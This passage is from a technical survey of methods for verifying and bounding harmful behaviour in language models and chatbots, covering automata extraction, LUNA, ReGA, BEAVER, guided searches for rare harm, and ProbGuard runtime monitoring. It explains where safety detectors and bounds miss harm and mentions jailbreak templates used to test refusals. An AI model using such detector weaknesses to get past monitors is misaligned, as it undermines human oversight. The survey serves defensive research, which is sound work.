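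Adriaensen and Maene extracted *Moore machines*, which are finite automata that give each state an output label from any finite set, not just "accept" or "reject". They trained very small transformers, with one layer and 16 numbers per token, on seven languages, three times per language. In 19 of the 21 runs, the extraction recovered exactly the machine that had generated the training data, usually in a fraction of a second.

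Two of those 19 successes were for Parity, which the transformers had not learned. They had trained on strings of 32 symbols, and on strings of 100 symbols their accuracy near the end was 46%, about the same as guessing. On average they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. The extraction still returned the perfect two-state Parity machine in two of the three runs, because the comparison ended before reaching a string long enough to show the difference. So a small extracted machine is weak evidence that the network follows the same rule, especially on long inputs such as a 20-turn conversation.

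The extracted machines did reveal a failure that ordinary scores can hide. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings, the machines for several languages lacked the "garbage" state, which represents strings that have already broken the rule and cannot recover. The training data contained no such strings, and the transformers had not learned to reject them. A common measure, which counts a string as accepted only if the transformer predicts every symbol in it to be valid, can still give such a transformer a perfect score.

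Partitioning the activations also assumes that different states occupy different regions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested this on three artificial languages. The transformers predicted two of them perfectly, and their activations cleanly separated the automaton's states. On the third, the best transformer reached 98.3% accuracy, but its activations for different states were mixed together, so no simple boundary could have recovered the automaton from them. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) uses automata as a precedent for how a language model might reuse internal states, but explicitly does not claim that transformers are literally finite automata.

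### LUNA fits a Markov chain to a language model

Extraction by queries works best with a small alphabet and yes-or-no answers, but a language model has neither. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) fitted a probabilistic model to the internal activity of Alpaca-7b, a language model with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), instead of searching for an equivalent machine. The fitted model's states describe single tokens within one text, not turns of a conversation.

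For a model of this size, the layers together output 131,072 numbers per token. LUNA first compresses these with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It then forms abstract states using either a grid or clustering. The grid method keeps 3, 5 or 10 directions and divides each into 5, 10 or 15 intervals. The clustering method keeps at least 512 directions and groups nearby points into 200, 400 or 600 clusters.

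Each text now becomes a sequence of abstract states, and LUNA estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If the data contain 100 moves out of state A and 30 of them go to B, the estimated probability of A → B is 0.3. LUNA can instead fit a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that a second, unobserved layer of states generates the observed ones. Combining the options gave 180 settings.

Song and colleagues used these models to detect three kinds of abnormal text: sentences rewritten in an unusual style, such as Shakespeare's; adversarial inputs, in which somebody has changed a few words to cause a mistake; and false answers to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Another language model labelled which answers were false. For the first two kinds, the detector uses the transition probabilities, since unusual text should produce unusual transitions. For the third, each abstract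 state is assigned the average truthfulness of the training answers that passed through it, and the detector averages these values over the states that the new answer passes through.

They scored the detectors by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen abnormal text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

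| Task | Mean over 180 settings | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial inputs | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| False answers | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Song and colleagues highlight a score of 0.83, but this was the best of 180 attempts, and half of the settings scored 0.56 or less on the same task. The best setting used a grid with more than 100 billion cells, while the adversarial dataset had only 11,484 texts, so nearly all the cells must have been empty. The five best settings for every task were plain Markov chains, so the extra layer of the hidden Markov model did not help.

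### Why a good detector is not an over-approximation

Song and colleagues define transitions almost as existential abstraction does, with an abstract transition wherever there is a concrete one. But they take their concrete transitions from recorded data, so a missing transition means that nobody observed the move, not that the move is impossible, as it would in an over-approximation.

*ProbGuard* (2025), which fits Markov chains to the behaviour of AI agents, warns that sparse or biased data can wrongly imply that some states are unreachable. Suppose, for example, that a language model moves from some abstract state to a harmful one with probability 1 in 5,000, and that the data contain 1,000 visits to the first state. The chance that none of them shows the harmful move is 0.9998^1000, or about 82%. If none does, the fitted chain gives the move a probability of zero, and a model checker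 will report that harm is unreachable unless there is another route to it.

Averaging the labels also breaks the rule that a block is bad if any of its members is bad. If 999 truthful answers and one false answer pass through a state, its average label is almost perfectly truthful.

Better detection scores also don't show that a model is closer to soundness. Detection is a much easier task, because a detector only needs to give abnormal texts higher scores on the whole, and it can do this with a model that omits many behaviours. Even a perfect ROC AUC would apply only to the texts in the test set. Conversely, a model in which every state can lead to every other state, including the harmful ones, is a sound over-approximation of any language model but detects nothing.

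### Larger language models

Detectors have improved considerably since LUNA. *PoLLMgraph* (2024) applied Markov chains and hidden Markov models to internal states to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements. In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) criticise LUNA for needing hundreds to millions of states, and they avoid this by modelling only what is relevant to safety. They feed 640 safe and harmful texts through a language model and use PCA to find the eight directions along which its middle-layer activations vary most. Clustering the activations along those directions gives just 32 abstract states.

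On six open models of about 7 billion parameters, the resulting detector reached an average ROC AUC of 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations. Each "conversation" was one prompt with one response. With the threshold that had worked best on the original texts, the detector caught 87% of harmful texts in datasets from other sources and let 97% of ordinary ones through. For Koala, one of the six models, it caught only 53% of the harmful texts.

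The 32-state chain built by Wei and colleagues is small enough to model-check easily, but it cannot be used to calculate the probability of harm. They estimate its transition probabilities from safe texts only, so that any unusual move counts as suspicious. The chain therefore leaves out the behaviour that a safety requirement is about.

Researchers have also extracted automata from language models by querying them, under heavy restrictions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to produce automata with a probability for each next symbol, comparing probabilities within a tolerance. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, applied a related algorithm to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, while allowing it to output only digits. They drew 10,000 numbers between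 0 and 1 from GPT-2 and as many from the extracted automaton, and statistical tests found no difference between the two sets. They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, out of a full vocabulary of about 50,000. The two sets still matched on a test that sorted the numbers into 10 intervals, but differed clearly when the test used 20.

Models with 7 billion parameters are small by the standards of 2026, and outsiders cannot test methods that read internal activations on the leading commercial models, whose developers keep the activations private. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) avoids both problems by using only records of behaviour, so its method works for a language model of any size. It builds compact finite-state machines from logs of agents' steps on eight datasets. Construction takes milliseconds, and the machines can be used to predict an agent's next step or warn that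 a run is likely to fail. But the method learns from positive examples only, so a machine omits any step that is not in the logs, even if the agent could take it.

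## Can a language model's possible outputs be checked directly?

The fitted models in the previous section leave out an unknown amount of behaviour. Anyone who can read a language model's token probabilities can avoid this problem, at least for a single response. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so subtracting the total probability of the explored responses from 1 gives the exact probability of the unexplored ones.

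### Adding up the branches

For a fixed prompt, the possible responses form a tree whose root is the empty response. Each branch adds one token, and a response is complete when the language model produces a special end token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. One run of the model, called a *forward pass*, gives the probabilities of all the branches leaving one point.

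Suppose a language model has only three tokens (*ok*, *bad* and *end*) and must never output *bad*. The numbers are again invented.

| Text so far | ok | bad | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| ok | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| ok ok | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The first forward pass shows that the response has a 0.25 probability of ending immediately, which makes it safe, and a 0.05 probability of immediately violating the requirement. The remaining 0.70 is the probability that it starts with *ok*, in which case it could still be safe or violate the requirement. The probability of a violation is therefore between 0.05 and 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.75. The second pass splits the 0.70 for *ok* into 0.42 safe, 0.07 violating and 0.21 still unknown. The third pass does the same for *ok ok*.

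| Forward passes | Safe | Violating | Unknown | Bounds on the probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.141 | 0.042 | 0.141 to 0.183 |

After three passes, we know that *bad* appears with probability at most 0.2, even though we haven't examined the responses that begin *ok ok ok*. A stricter limit of 0.1 already fails after two passes.

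The bounds are sound because every response belongs to exactly one of the three groups, and the probabilities of all the responses that extend a given text add up to the probability of that text. This assumes that the language model always stops eventually, which a length limit ensures. The bounds have no sampling error and hold wherever the exploration stops.

### What discarded probability does to a verdict

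Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, so any practical method has to ignore most branches. LLMCHECKER, a tool by Gross and colleagues for bounded PCTL checking, selects the most likely tokens at each step until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has k of them. It repeats this for every branch it keeps, up to a maximum length. The discarded tokens at each step lead to a terminal state, where the text stops. A separate program gives each text a number, such as a count of gendered words or a sentiment score. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, and the model checker Storm evaluates PCTL formulas on it.

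Storm's answer is exact for this chain, but it can be badly wrong for the language model. With α = 0.9, the rule keeps *ok* and *end* and discards *bad* at every step of the three-token example. The chain then contains no violation, so Storm returns a probability of 0. The real probability of *bad* within three tokens is 0.141, all of it in the discarded part. This is a serious weakness for safety, since developers train language models to make harmful continuations unlikely.

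The same problem affects the published results. Gross and colleagues gave several models the opening "The player won because" and checked whether the next five tokens leaned towards male or female terms, with α = 0.8 and at most 15 tokens per step. For Mistral-7B, the probability that they leaned male was 0.0365. The chain had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. But if each step kept only 80% of the probability, five steps kept just 0.8^5, or 33%, of the total, so the true probability could lie anywhere between 0.0365 and about 0.71. It could be higher still if the cap of 15 tokens took effect. For Gemma-7B, the probability was zero for both genders, but Gross and colleagues note that this model produced no useful output for the prompt.

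In a smaller test over two tokens, raising the cap from 9 tokens to 32,000 increased the chain from 499 states to 9,637 and the result from 0.004 to 0.005.

This is easy to fix because Gross and colleagues do not rescale the kept probabilities to add up to 1, so the discarded probability is still in the chain. A second Storm query could compute the probability of ending in the terminal state because of a discarded token. Adding this to the first result gives a sound upper bound, though often a weak one. Without the second query, a result of zero shows only that the kept tokens contain no violation. That would be enough for a deployed system that never samples the discarded tokens either.

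### BEAVER explores the likeliest text first

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes both bounds throughout the search. It stores explored texts in a *token trie*, a tree in which texts with the same opening share a path. The tree's leaves, called the *frontier*, are either complete responses or unfinished texts. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unfinished text, runs the network on it once, adds the new leaves and updates the bounds. It may drop very unlikely tokens to save memory, but it counts their probability as unknown, so the bounds stay sound.

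The original method requires a *prefix-closed* constraint: if a text meets the constraint, so does every beginning of that text, so nothing added later can repair a violation. One example is "the response contains no deletion command." The constraint "the response is a date such as 2024-10-15" doesn't qualify, because "2024" is not a valid date but can become one as more text is added. A ban on harmful content qualifies if harmful content counts as a violation whatever follows it, as in the four-state example, where *harmful* is a trap. BEAVER can then discard a whole branch at the first forbidden token and subtract its probability from the upper bound on safe responses. Suresh and colleagues later lifted the restriction. The revised method accepts any judge that gives a definite and repeatable verdict on complete responses, and it cuts branches early only to save time.

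The baseline for BEAVER is a simpler method that is also sound. It samples complete responses, computes the exact probability of each, and adds it to the safe or the violating total. But it keeps drawing the same likely responses, and a repeated response adds nothing to the totals. In a made-up example about shell commands, ten samples use 34 forward passes and yield only four different responses. These bound the probability of a safe command between 0.448 and 0.93, while BEAVER bounds it between 0.7 and 0.8 in ten passes. For real language models with equal computing budgets, *Beaver*, the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports that BEAVER's bounds were 6 to 8 times tighter than the sampling method's and that it found 3 to 4 times as many high-risk cases. The tasks included mathematical problems, leaks of private email addresses and insecure code.

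Suresh and colleagues prove that BEAVER gets every unfinished text below a given probability ε in the fewest forward passes possible for a method that extends one text per pass. Any such method must extend every text above ε, and BEAVER extends only those. The number of passes needed for a given ε therefore depends on the language model and the prompt, and changing the order of exploration cannot reduce it.

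They measured the computing resources this takes for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 prompts that push it to complete sentences in a toxic way. Responses were limited to 32 tokens, and an automatic classifier labeled them as toxic or not. A prompt is "risky" if the bounds prove that the probability of a toxic response is above 10%, "safe" if they prove that it is below 10%, and "open" otherwise.

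| ε | Mean forward passes per prompt | Mean gap between the bounds | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.268 | 48 | 134 | 118 |
| 0.001 | 561 | 0.224 | 53 | 144 | 103 |
| 0.0001 | 4,068 | 0.178 | 54 | 151 | 95 |

Each row needs about seven times as many forward passes as the one before, and narrows the gap by only about 0.045. Proving that harm has probability at most 0.01 would require bringing the unknown part below 0.01, which at this rate would take far more passes. Email addresses were much easier to check because the likely answers were few and short. BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 passes per prompt, and the mean gap was at most 0.043 for each of the five models tested.

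Proving that a refusal is safe can be especially hard, because a language model can word a refusal in so many ways that each one is very improbable. Suresh and colleagues encountered this problem with reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They sampled the reasoning and applied BEAVER to the answer that follows it. In 301 cases, the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER certified one of the answers as safe, found nine risky, and left the other 291 undecided.

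The soundness proof also assumes that the token probabilities are fixed, but the software that runs a language model can return slightly different probabilities for the same text on different runs. This probably matters little for most prompts, since no category changed by more than two prompts out of 300 when Suresh and colleagues repeated an experiment with a larger budget.

### Searching for rare harm

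When harm is very rare, searching for it directly may be more useful than exploring the most likely text first. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the network's internal activations to guide the search. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt and average the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with harm. The search then favours texts that are reasonably probable and whose activations point in this direction. Whenever the judge flags a text as harmful, the program adds that text's exact probability to a running total.

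The activations are not guaranteed to guide the search well. Poor guidance only makes the total smaller, though, and the total is always a sound lower bound on the probability of harm.

Nazeri and colleagues tested this on four requests for dangerous or criminal information, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. Ordinary sampling with the same budget never produced a harmful response, so the standard confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson) always had a lower limit of zero. The guided search found a positive lower bound in 38 of 40 settings. These bounds are mostly tiny, ranging from about 10^-34 to 10^-6. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B, the guided search showed that the probability of harm was at least 6 × 10^-7, while sampling gave an upper limit of 0.049 with 95% confidence. The upper limit is about 80,000 times the lower bound, so the model's safety remains very uncertain.

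The experiments show that discarding unlikely tokens before sampling, a method raised in the first section, does not make harm impossible. All 40 settings allowed only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step, yet the search found harmful responses in almost all of them. In one case, it found an improbable token that always stayed among the top ten and led to harmful text whenever the model produced it.

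A lower bound can show that a language model fails a requirement such as P≤0.01 [ F harmful ], but not that it passes. For harm that is less rare, BEAVER also seems to be better than the guided search at finding failures. Suresh and colleagues, who developed BEAVER, reimplemented the guided search and ran both methods on 50 prompts per task. For toxic completions by Gemma-3-12B, the guided search proved 20 of the 50 prompts risky, and BEAVER proved 47 risky. Besides being run by BEAVER's developers, the comparison used prompts where violations are common, so it does not show which method is better at finding one-in-a-million events.

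Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, returned to bounded trees to measure how likely a model is to give a harmful response to a request it has refused. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the usual test, where the models always chose the most likely next token, none of them complied with any of the requests. Kapoor and colleagues then built a tree of likely responses to each request with the α and k rule of LLMCHECKER, treated the discarded probability as unknown, and had a language model judge the leaves. The harmful probability was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, about 100 times the 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.004 for each of two Qwen models.

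Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the tree predicts what the models write. They combined 30 of the requests with 18 known jailbreak templates, which are standard wordings meant to get around a refusal. They sampled 100 responses to each of the 540 prompts and had a different judge label them. Prompts with more harmful probability in the tree tended to produce more harmful responses. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was between 0.53 and 0.73 for the four models.

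This makes the tree useful for comparing models or choosing what to test next, but its probabilities are not guarantees. In the experiments for which Kapoor and colleagues give settings, they kept at most two tokens per step and stopped after eight tokens. Such a tree has at most 256 leaves, each containing only the first few words of a response, so a judge has to predict whether the rest will be harmful. A response that begins "Sure, here is" may well continue with forbidden material, but it may also turn out to be useless or end in a refusal. Kapoor and colleagues also state that their probabilities hold only for the judges they used.

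### When the prompt is the whole state

Exact checking works when a language model only has to choose between a few actions in a small environment. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb use the model as a *memoryless policy*, a rule that chooses an action based only on the current state.

One of the test environments is a frozen lake with 16 cells. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner without falling into any of four holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways. The prompt describes the grid and the rules, gives the current position, and asks for one of four directions. It does not mention earlier moves.

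The verification program works as follows:

1. It turns the current state into a prompt and sends it to the language model.
2. It reads an action from the response. If the response names no valid action, the program uses a default action or reports an error.
3. It looks up where this action can lead, and repeats the process for each new state.
4. When there are no new states left, it passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm.

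The holes and the goal end the game, so only 11 cells require a decision, and 11 prompts are enough to determine the language model's behaviour completely. Storm can then compute the probability of ever falling into a hole. Nothing has to be discarded, and the number of states does not grow with the length of the game.

This works because any two histories that end in the same cell produce exactly the same prompt, so the language model's possible outputs are the same for both. The abstraction from the earlier sections, in which one abstract state stands for many histories, is therefore exact here.

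Gross and colleagues also fix the random seed, so that the same prompt always gets the same response. The result applies only to that seed, prompt wording and description of the lake. They could not check the language models' random behaviour because Ollama, the software they used to run the models, did not provide token probabilities. They also applied the method to a taxi that must not run out of fuel and a trader who must not go bankrupt. The language models generally did worse than small networks trained for each task.

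### From one response to a conversation

A chatbot's prompt normally contains the whole conversation, so different conversations almost never produce the same prompt. A developer could replace the transcript with an entry from a short list of summaries, such as "the user has been refused once". The prompt would then leave out everything else the user had said, and each new message would still be free text.

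If the transcript stays, the tree grows with every turn. BEAVER's experiments on toxic text stopped at 32 tokens, while twenty responses of 200 tokens each come to 4,000, not counting the user's messages. The unknown probability also accumulates. Suppose a search could settle 80% of the probability on every turn, roughly what BEAVER achieved for Qwen3-4B with its largest budget. If no conversation ends early, the settled part after 20 turns is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Reaching even 1% would require a separate search on the second turn for each response explored on the first, and so on for every later turn.

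User messages pose a different problem because their probabilities are unknown. All the methods for bounding a response rely on an unexplored branch adding no more than its own probability to the total. This limit doesn't apply when a user can choose any message, however unusual. If even one possible message remains unexplored, it could lead to the worst case, so the upper bound on the probability of harm stays at 1. Lower bounds still hold, since any message that leads to harm with probability 0.3 shows that the worst case is at least 0.3.

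A second language model could play the user and supply the message probabilities, but the bounds would then hold only for that simulated user. Small differences in wording can change the output probabilities. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their prompt with near-synonyms, "athlete" and "champ" gave much higher probabilities of male-leaning text than "contestant" and "jock".

Outsiders often cannot use these methods on the most capable models. Kapoor and colleagues chose open models because building their trees requires token probabilities, and many commercial interfaces return only text. Some return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which is enough to compute sound bounds if all other tokens are treated as unknown, but the gap between the upper and lower bounds will be wider. A developer with full access to its own model could compute the bounds internally,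 but the tree would still grow and the user would still be unknown.

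## How is a finite model of a conversation built?

The search trees in the previous section grow with every turn because they keep the full text. A smaller model keeps only a label or a few facts about each turn and describes how conversations move from one label or set of facts to another. Somebody has to choose what to keep, which the designers of older chatbots had already done.

### Scripted chatbots have a finite flow

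A hotel-booking chatbot might ask for dates, offer a room, ask the user to confirm, and take payment. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) explains how such "intent-based" chatbots work. A classifier assigns each user message to one of a fixed list of intents, such as "book" or "cancel", and extracts details such as dates. The software then chooses the next action, typically by hard-coded rules. The developer has designed every reply in advance.

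The flow of such a chatbot is already a finite model, so a model checker can examine it before anyone writes the code. Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo (2023), in *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows*, provide templates for translating a flow into UPPAAL, a model checker for finite-state machines with clocks. According to *UPPAAi* (2026), UPPAAL can exhaustively check whether a state is reachable, whether something bad never happens, whether something good eventually happens, and whether the system can get stuck. *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020) used UPPAAL on the state machine of a coronavirus chatbot.

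Suppose the hotel chatbot lets users change their dates after confirming, then sends them straight to payment. This violates the requirement "the chatbot never charges for dates the user has not confirmed", and UPPAAL would return the path *confirm, change dates, pay*, which testers could easily miss. Silva and colleagues evaluated their approach by asking developers to use it. The developers found it helpful for designing flows and refining requirements, but this feedback does not show how many faults the method catches.

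If the finished code follows the flow, the verdict holds no matter what users type. The classifier may mistake "don't confirm" for "confirm", but a model that allows any intent at any stage includes the path the chatbot takes after that mistake. The verdict guarantees only that the chatbot classified a message as a confirmation before charging the user, who may not have meant to confirm.

The flow no longer covers the replies once a language model writes them. At the payment stage, a reply might promise a refund that doesn't exist or reveal another guest's address, and the flow represents neither event. If the language model also decides what happens next, it can skip stages, so the flow doesn't over-approximate even the order of events.

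A developer can keep part of the guarantee by using ordinary software to control the conversation's flow and letting the language model choose only among permitted moves. Dantas and colleagues describe verification systems that define the states in advance and treat the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that may return any of its possible answers. The model checker considers all these answers, so it can prove, for example, that payment never comes before confirmation, but it can't prove anything about the wording of a reply.

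### What to record about each turn

The table lists several candidates for the abstract state of a chatbot without a script, and includes the stages of a script for comparison. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that similar texts get similar numbers.

| Abstract state | Who or what assigns it | What it discards | Can a person read a counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
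| Stage of a scripted flow | The chatbot's software | Wording, and anything the script does not track | Yes, as a path through the designer's diagram |
| Dialogue act, such as "asks" or "reassures" | Human annotators or a trained classifier | Most of the content | Yes, but it does not show what anyone talked about |
| Truth values of chosen predicates | Program code for exact facts, a judge for the rest | Everything that no predicate mentions | Yes, as a list of facts at each turn |
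| Label from a judge | A phrase search, a classifier or a language model | Everything except the label | Yes, if the labels have clear definitions |
| Cluster of embeddings | A clustering algorithm | Differences within each cluster | Only after somebody has read examples from each cluster |

Dialogue acts suit requirements about the form of a conversation, such as "the therapist responds to distress before changing the subject". They are a poor choice for requirements about harmful content, because a cake recipe and instructions for making a poison would both be labeled "informing".

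Predicates and judge labels can express a safety requirement directly, but someone has to think of them first. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to create the labels instead. The language model reads records of an agent's runs, proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step. A standard algorithm, Alergia, then arranges the labelled sequences in a tree and merges points from which the observed continuations look alike. Two states can therefore share a label. For example, a first refusal and a sixth refusal in a conversation would remain separate states if the transcripts showed clearly different continuations.

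Clustering needs no list of categories. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) converts each step of an agent's run into numbers, groups similar steps, and chooses the number of groups by a standard measure of how well separated they are. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) uses clusters as the "modes" of a conversation and derives safety bounds from them. But nothing in a clustering algorithm makes it separate harmful turns from harmless ones, so they may end up in the same cluster if they differ less than two harmless topics do.

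Researchers can also try to recover a flow by talking to the chatbot. AGENTEVAL, the system in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), builds a workflow graph from natural-language conversations with an agent and uses it to generate tests. The graph contains only what came up in those conversations, so it is enough for choosing tests but not for a proof.

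In all these cases, the abstract state describes the system from outside, and the language model still responds to the full transcript. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the abstraction part of the system. A short program updates a summary from the previous summary, the agent's last action and the new observation, and the language model receives only the task and this summary. The summaries cut the average input by up to 71% in one collection of text-based tasks and up to 57% in another, with no detectable loss of success.

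This design could help model checking because histories with the same summary produce the same prompt, as in the frozen-lake example. But Chittepu and colleagues' summaries can contain text, so there may be many of them. The search also keeps whatever the agent needs to finish its tasks, which may not include the facts a safety requirement depends on.

### A model of therapy sessions

The most direct attempt to model-check a free conversation comes from research on therapy chatbots. *Do You Understand How I Feel?* (Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) models a session between a therapist and a patient and uses the model to check three requirements about empathy.

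Each speaker is a *stochastic hybrid automaton*, a machine that combines discrete states, random choices and quantities that change continuously. The discrete states are phases of the conversation. The continuous quantity is the speaker's *valence*, which measures how pleasant their emotional state is and follows an equation within each phase. A clock keeps the speaker in a phase for a fixed time, and then the speaker performs a dialogue act.

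The model first draws an act based on the current phase, then draws the next phase based on both the current phase and the act. The probabilities are relative frequencies in a set of transcripts, counted as in LUNA.

Dettori and colleagues took the phases and acts from MEMO, a collection of annotated counselling conversations. They took the typical length of an utterance from IEMOCAP, a collection of speech recordings with emotion labels, and also used it to train a classifier that added valence to the MEMO transcripts.

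They then compared three strategies for choosing the therapist's acts. The *random* strategy ignores the data, and the *data-driven* strategy follows the observed frequencies. The *high-valence* strategy always picks the act that most improves the patient's valence in the current phase.

They evaluated the requirements with *statistical model checking*, which runs many random simulations of a model and counts how often a requirement holds. This gives an estimate with a margin of error, unlike the backward calculation in the first section, which gives an exact probability. The table shows the interval for each probability.

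| Requirement | High-valence | Random | Data-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The therapist reaches "sympathetic reasoning" within the time limit | 0.74–0.84 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.67–0.77 |
| The session ends with the patient in a sufficiently positive state | 0.20–0.29 | 0.17–0.26 | 0.10–0.19 |
| A sufficiently positive state lasts for a minimum time | 0.94–1.00 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.91–0.99 |

Dettori and colleagues conclude that the high-valence strategy is more likely to meet each of the three requirements. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the high-valence strategy's interval overlaps the other strategy's in five of the six comparisons, all except the one with the data-driven strategy on how the session ends. Two of the requirements also concern the patient's valence, which the high-valence strategy is meant to raise.

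More simulations would narrow the intervals, but they would not make the model more like a real session. Dettori and colleagues tested that resemblance separately, using MEMO conversations they had set aside. They checked whether the observed transition probabilities fell within the ranges estimated from the model, and compared predicted and observed valence. They report that the model captures the main patterns with "good fidelity". These checks cover individual moves and average mood, but do not show whether 20% to 29% of real sessions would end well if a therapist followed the high-valence strategy.

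The study used transcripts of human counselling and involved no chatbot. The component that would turn a chosen act into a written response is left for future work. The probabilities are therefore weak evidence of what a language model would write or how a patient would react to it.

### Estimating transitions from transcripts

The same counting works for the four labels from the first section: *ordinary* (O), *probing* (P), *refused* (R) and *harmful* (H). Suppose that a judge has labelled four invented conversations of eight turns each:

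- O O P R R O O O
- O P R P O O O O
- O O R R O O O P
- O P P O P R O O

Each conversation contains seven transitions, which makes 28 in total. The table sorts them by where they start and end.

| From | To O | To P | To R | To H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the estimated transition matrix. For example, the conversation moves from *ordinary* to *probing* with probability 5/16, or about 0.31, and from *probing* to *refused* with probability 3/6, or 0.5.

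Like the Markov chain in the first section, this matrix mixes the user's behaviour with the language model's. To estimate a Markov decision process instead, one would also label each user message as ordinary or a push and count the transitions for each kind separately. This splits every row in two, so it requires more data.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) estimated real chains of this kind in *Old Habits Die Hard*, using two states for each behaviour, such as *refused* and *not refused*. With three open language models and six datasets, they generated 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns for each model-dataset pair. They identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. A manual review of 900 responses across all the behaviours they studied found that about 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

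On questions from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a language model should refuse, the next response was a refusal 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other response. Simhi and colleagues had placed similar questions next to each other, and this persistence largely disappeared when they shuffled the questions. The language models always chose the most likely next token, so the probabilities in these chains reflect the variety of questions and histories, not random sampling. The same language model can therefore have very different transition matrices for different users. Simhi and colleagues also found that turns before the latest one still had some influence, which a two-state chain cannot represent.

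One way to test an estimated chain is to predict later turns and compare the predictions with real conversations. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for language models that may change their answers to mathematical questions over several turns. At turn 10, the predicted accuracy was off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) made a similar comparison at every turn for a chain that records whether two language models agree. Because these tests concern common events, a chain could do well on them and still be badly wrong about an event that happens once in ten thousand conversations.

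In the invented example, *harmful* never occurs, so the estimated chain shares LUNA's flaw of giving unobserved transitions a probability of zero.

### ProbGuard, from predicates to warnings

*ProbGuard* addresses zero counts and uses the resulting chain to intervene while an agent is running. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The method has six steps.

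1. **Choose predicates.** A domain expert picks the facts that matter: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time away has reached the limit. Three predicates give at most eight abstract states, and the expert removes impossible combinations.
2. **Record runs and count transitions.** The program converts each observation into truth values and counts the moves between abstract states.
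3. **Smooth the counts.** It adds 1 to the count of every *valid* transition, including those it never observed. An expert defines which transitions are valid. In the driving application, for instance, a car that has crashed cannot go on to reach its destination.
4. **Build the chain.** The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is (nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ), where nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of observed moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of valid transitions out of i. Invalid transitions get probability 0.
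5. **Ask the safety query.** At each decision, the program looks up the current abstract state and asks the model checker PRISM for P=? [ G ¬unsafe ], the probability of staying safe from there on.
6. **Compare with a threshold.** If the probability is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, the program intervenes. It can stop the agent, or it can re-prompt the language model with the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that caused the alarm.

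The result of applying the smoothing formula to the invented conversations depends heavily on step 3. A user can ask for forbidden material at any time, so it is hard to rule out any transition from the first three states. If all four next states are valid, smoothing adds 4 to each row's total.

| From | To O | To P | To R | To H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| P | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
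| R | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

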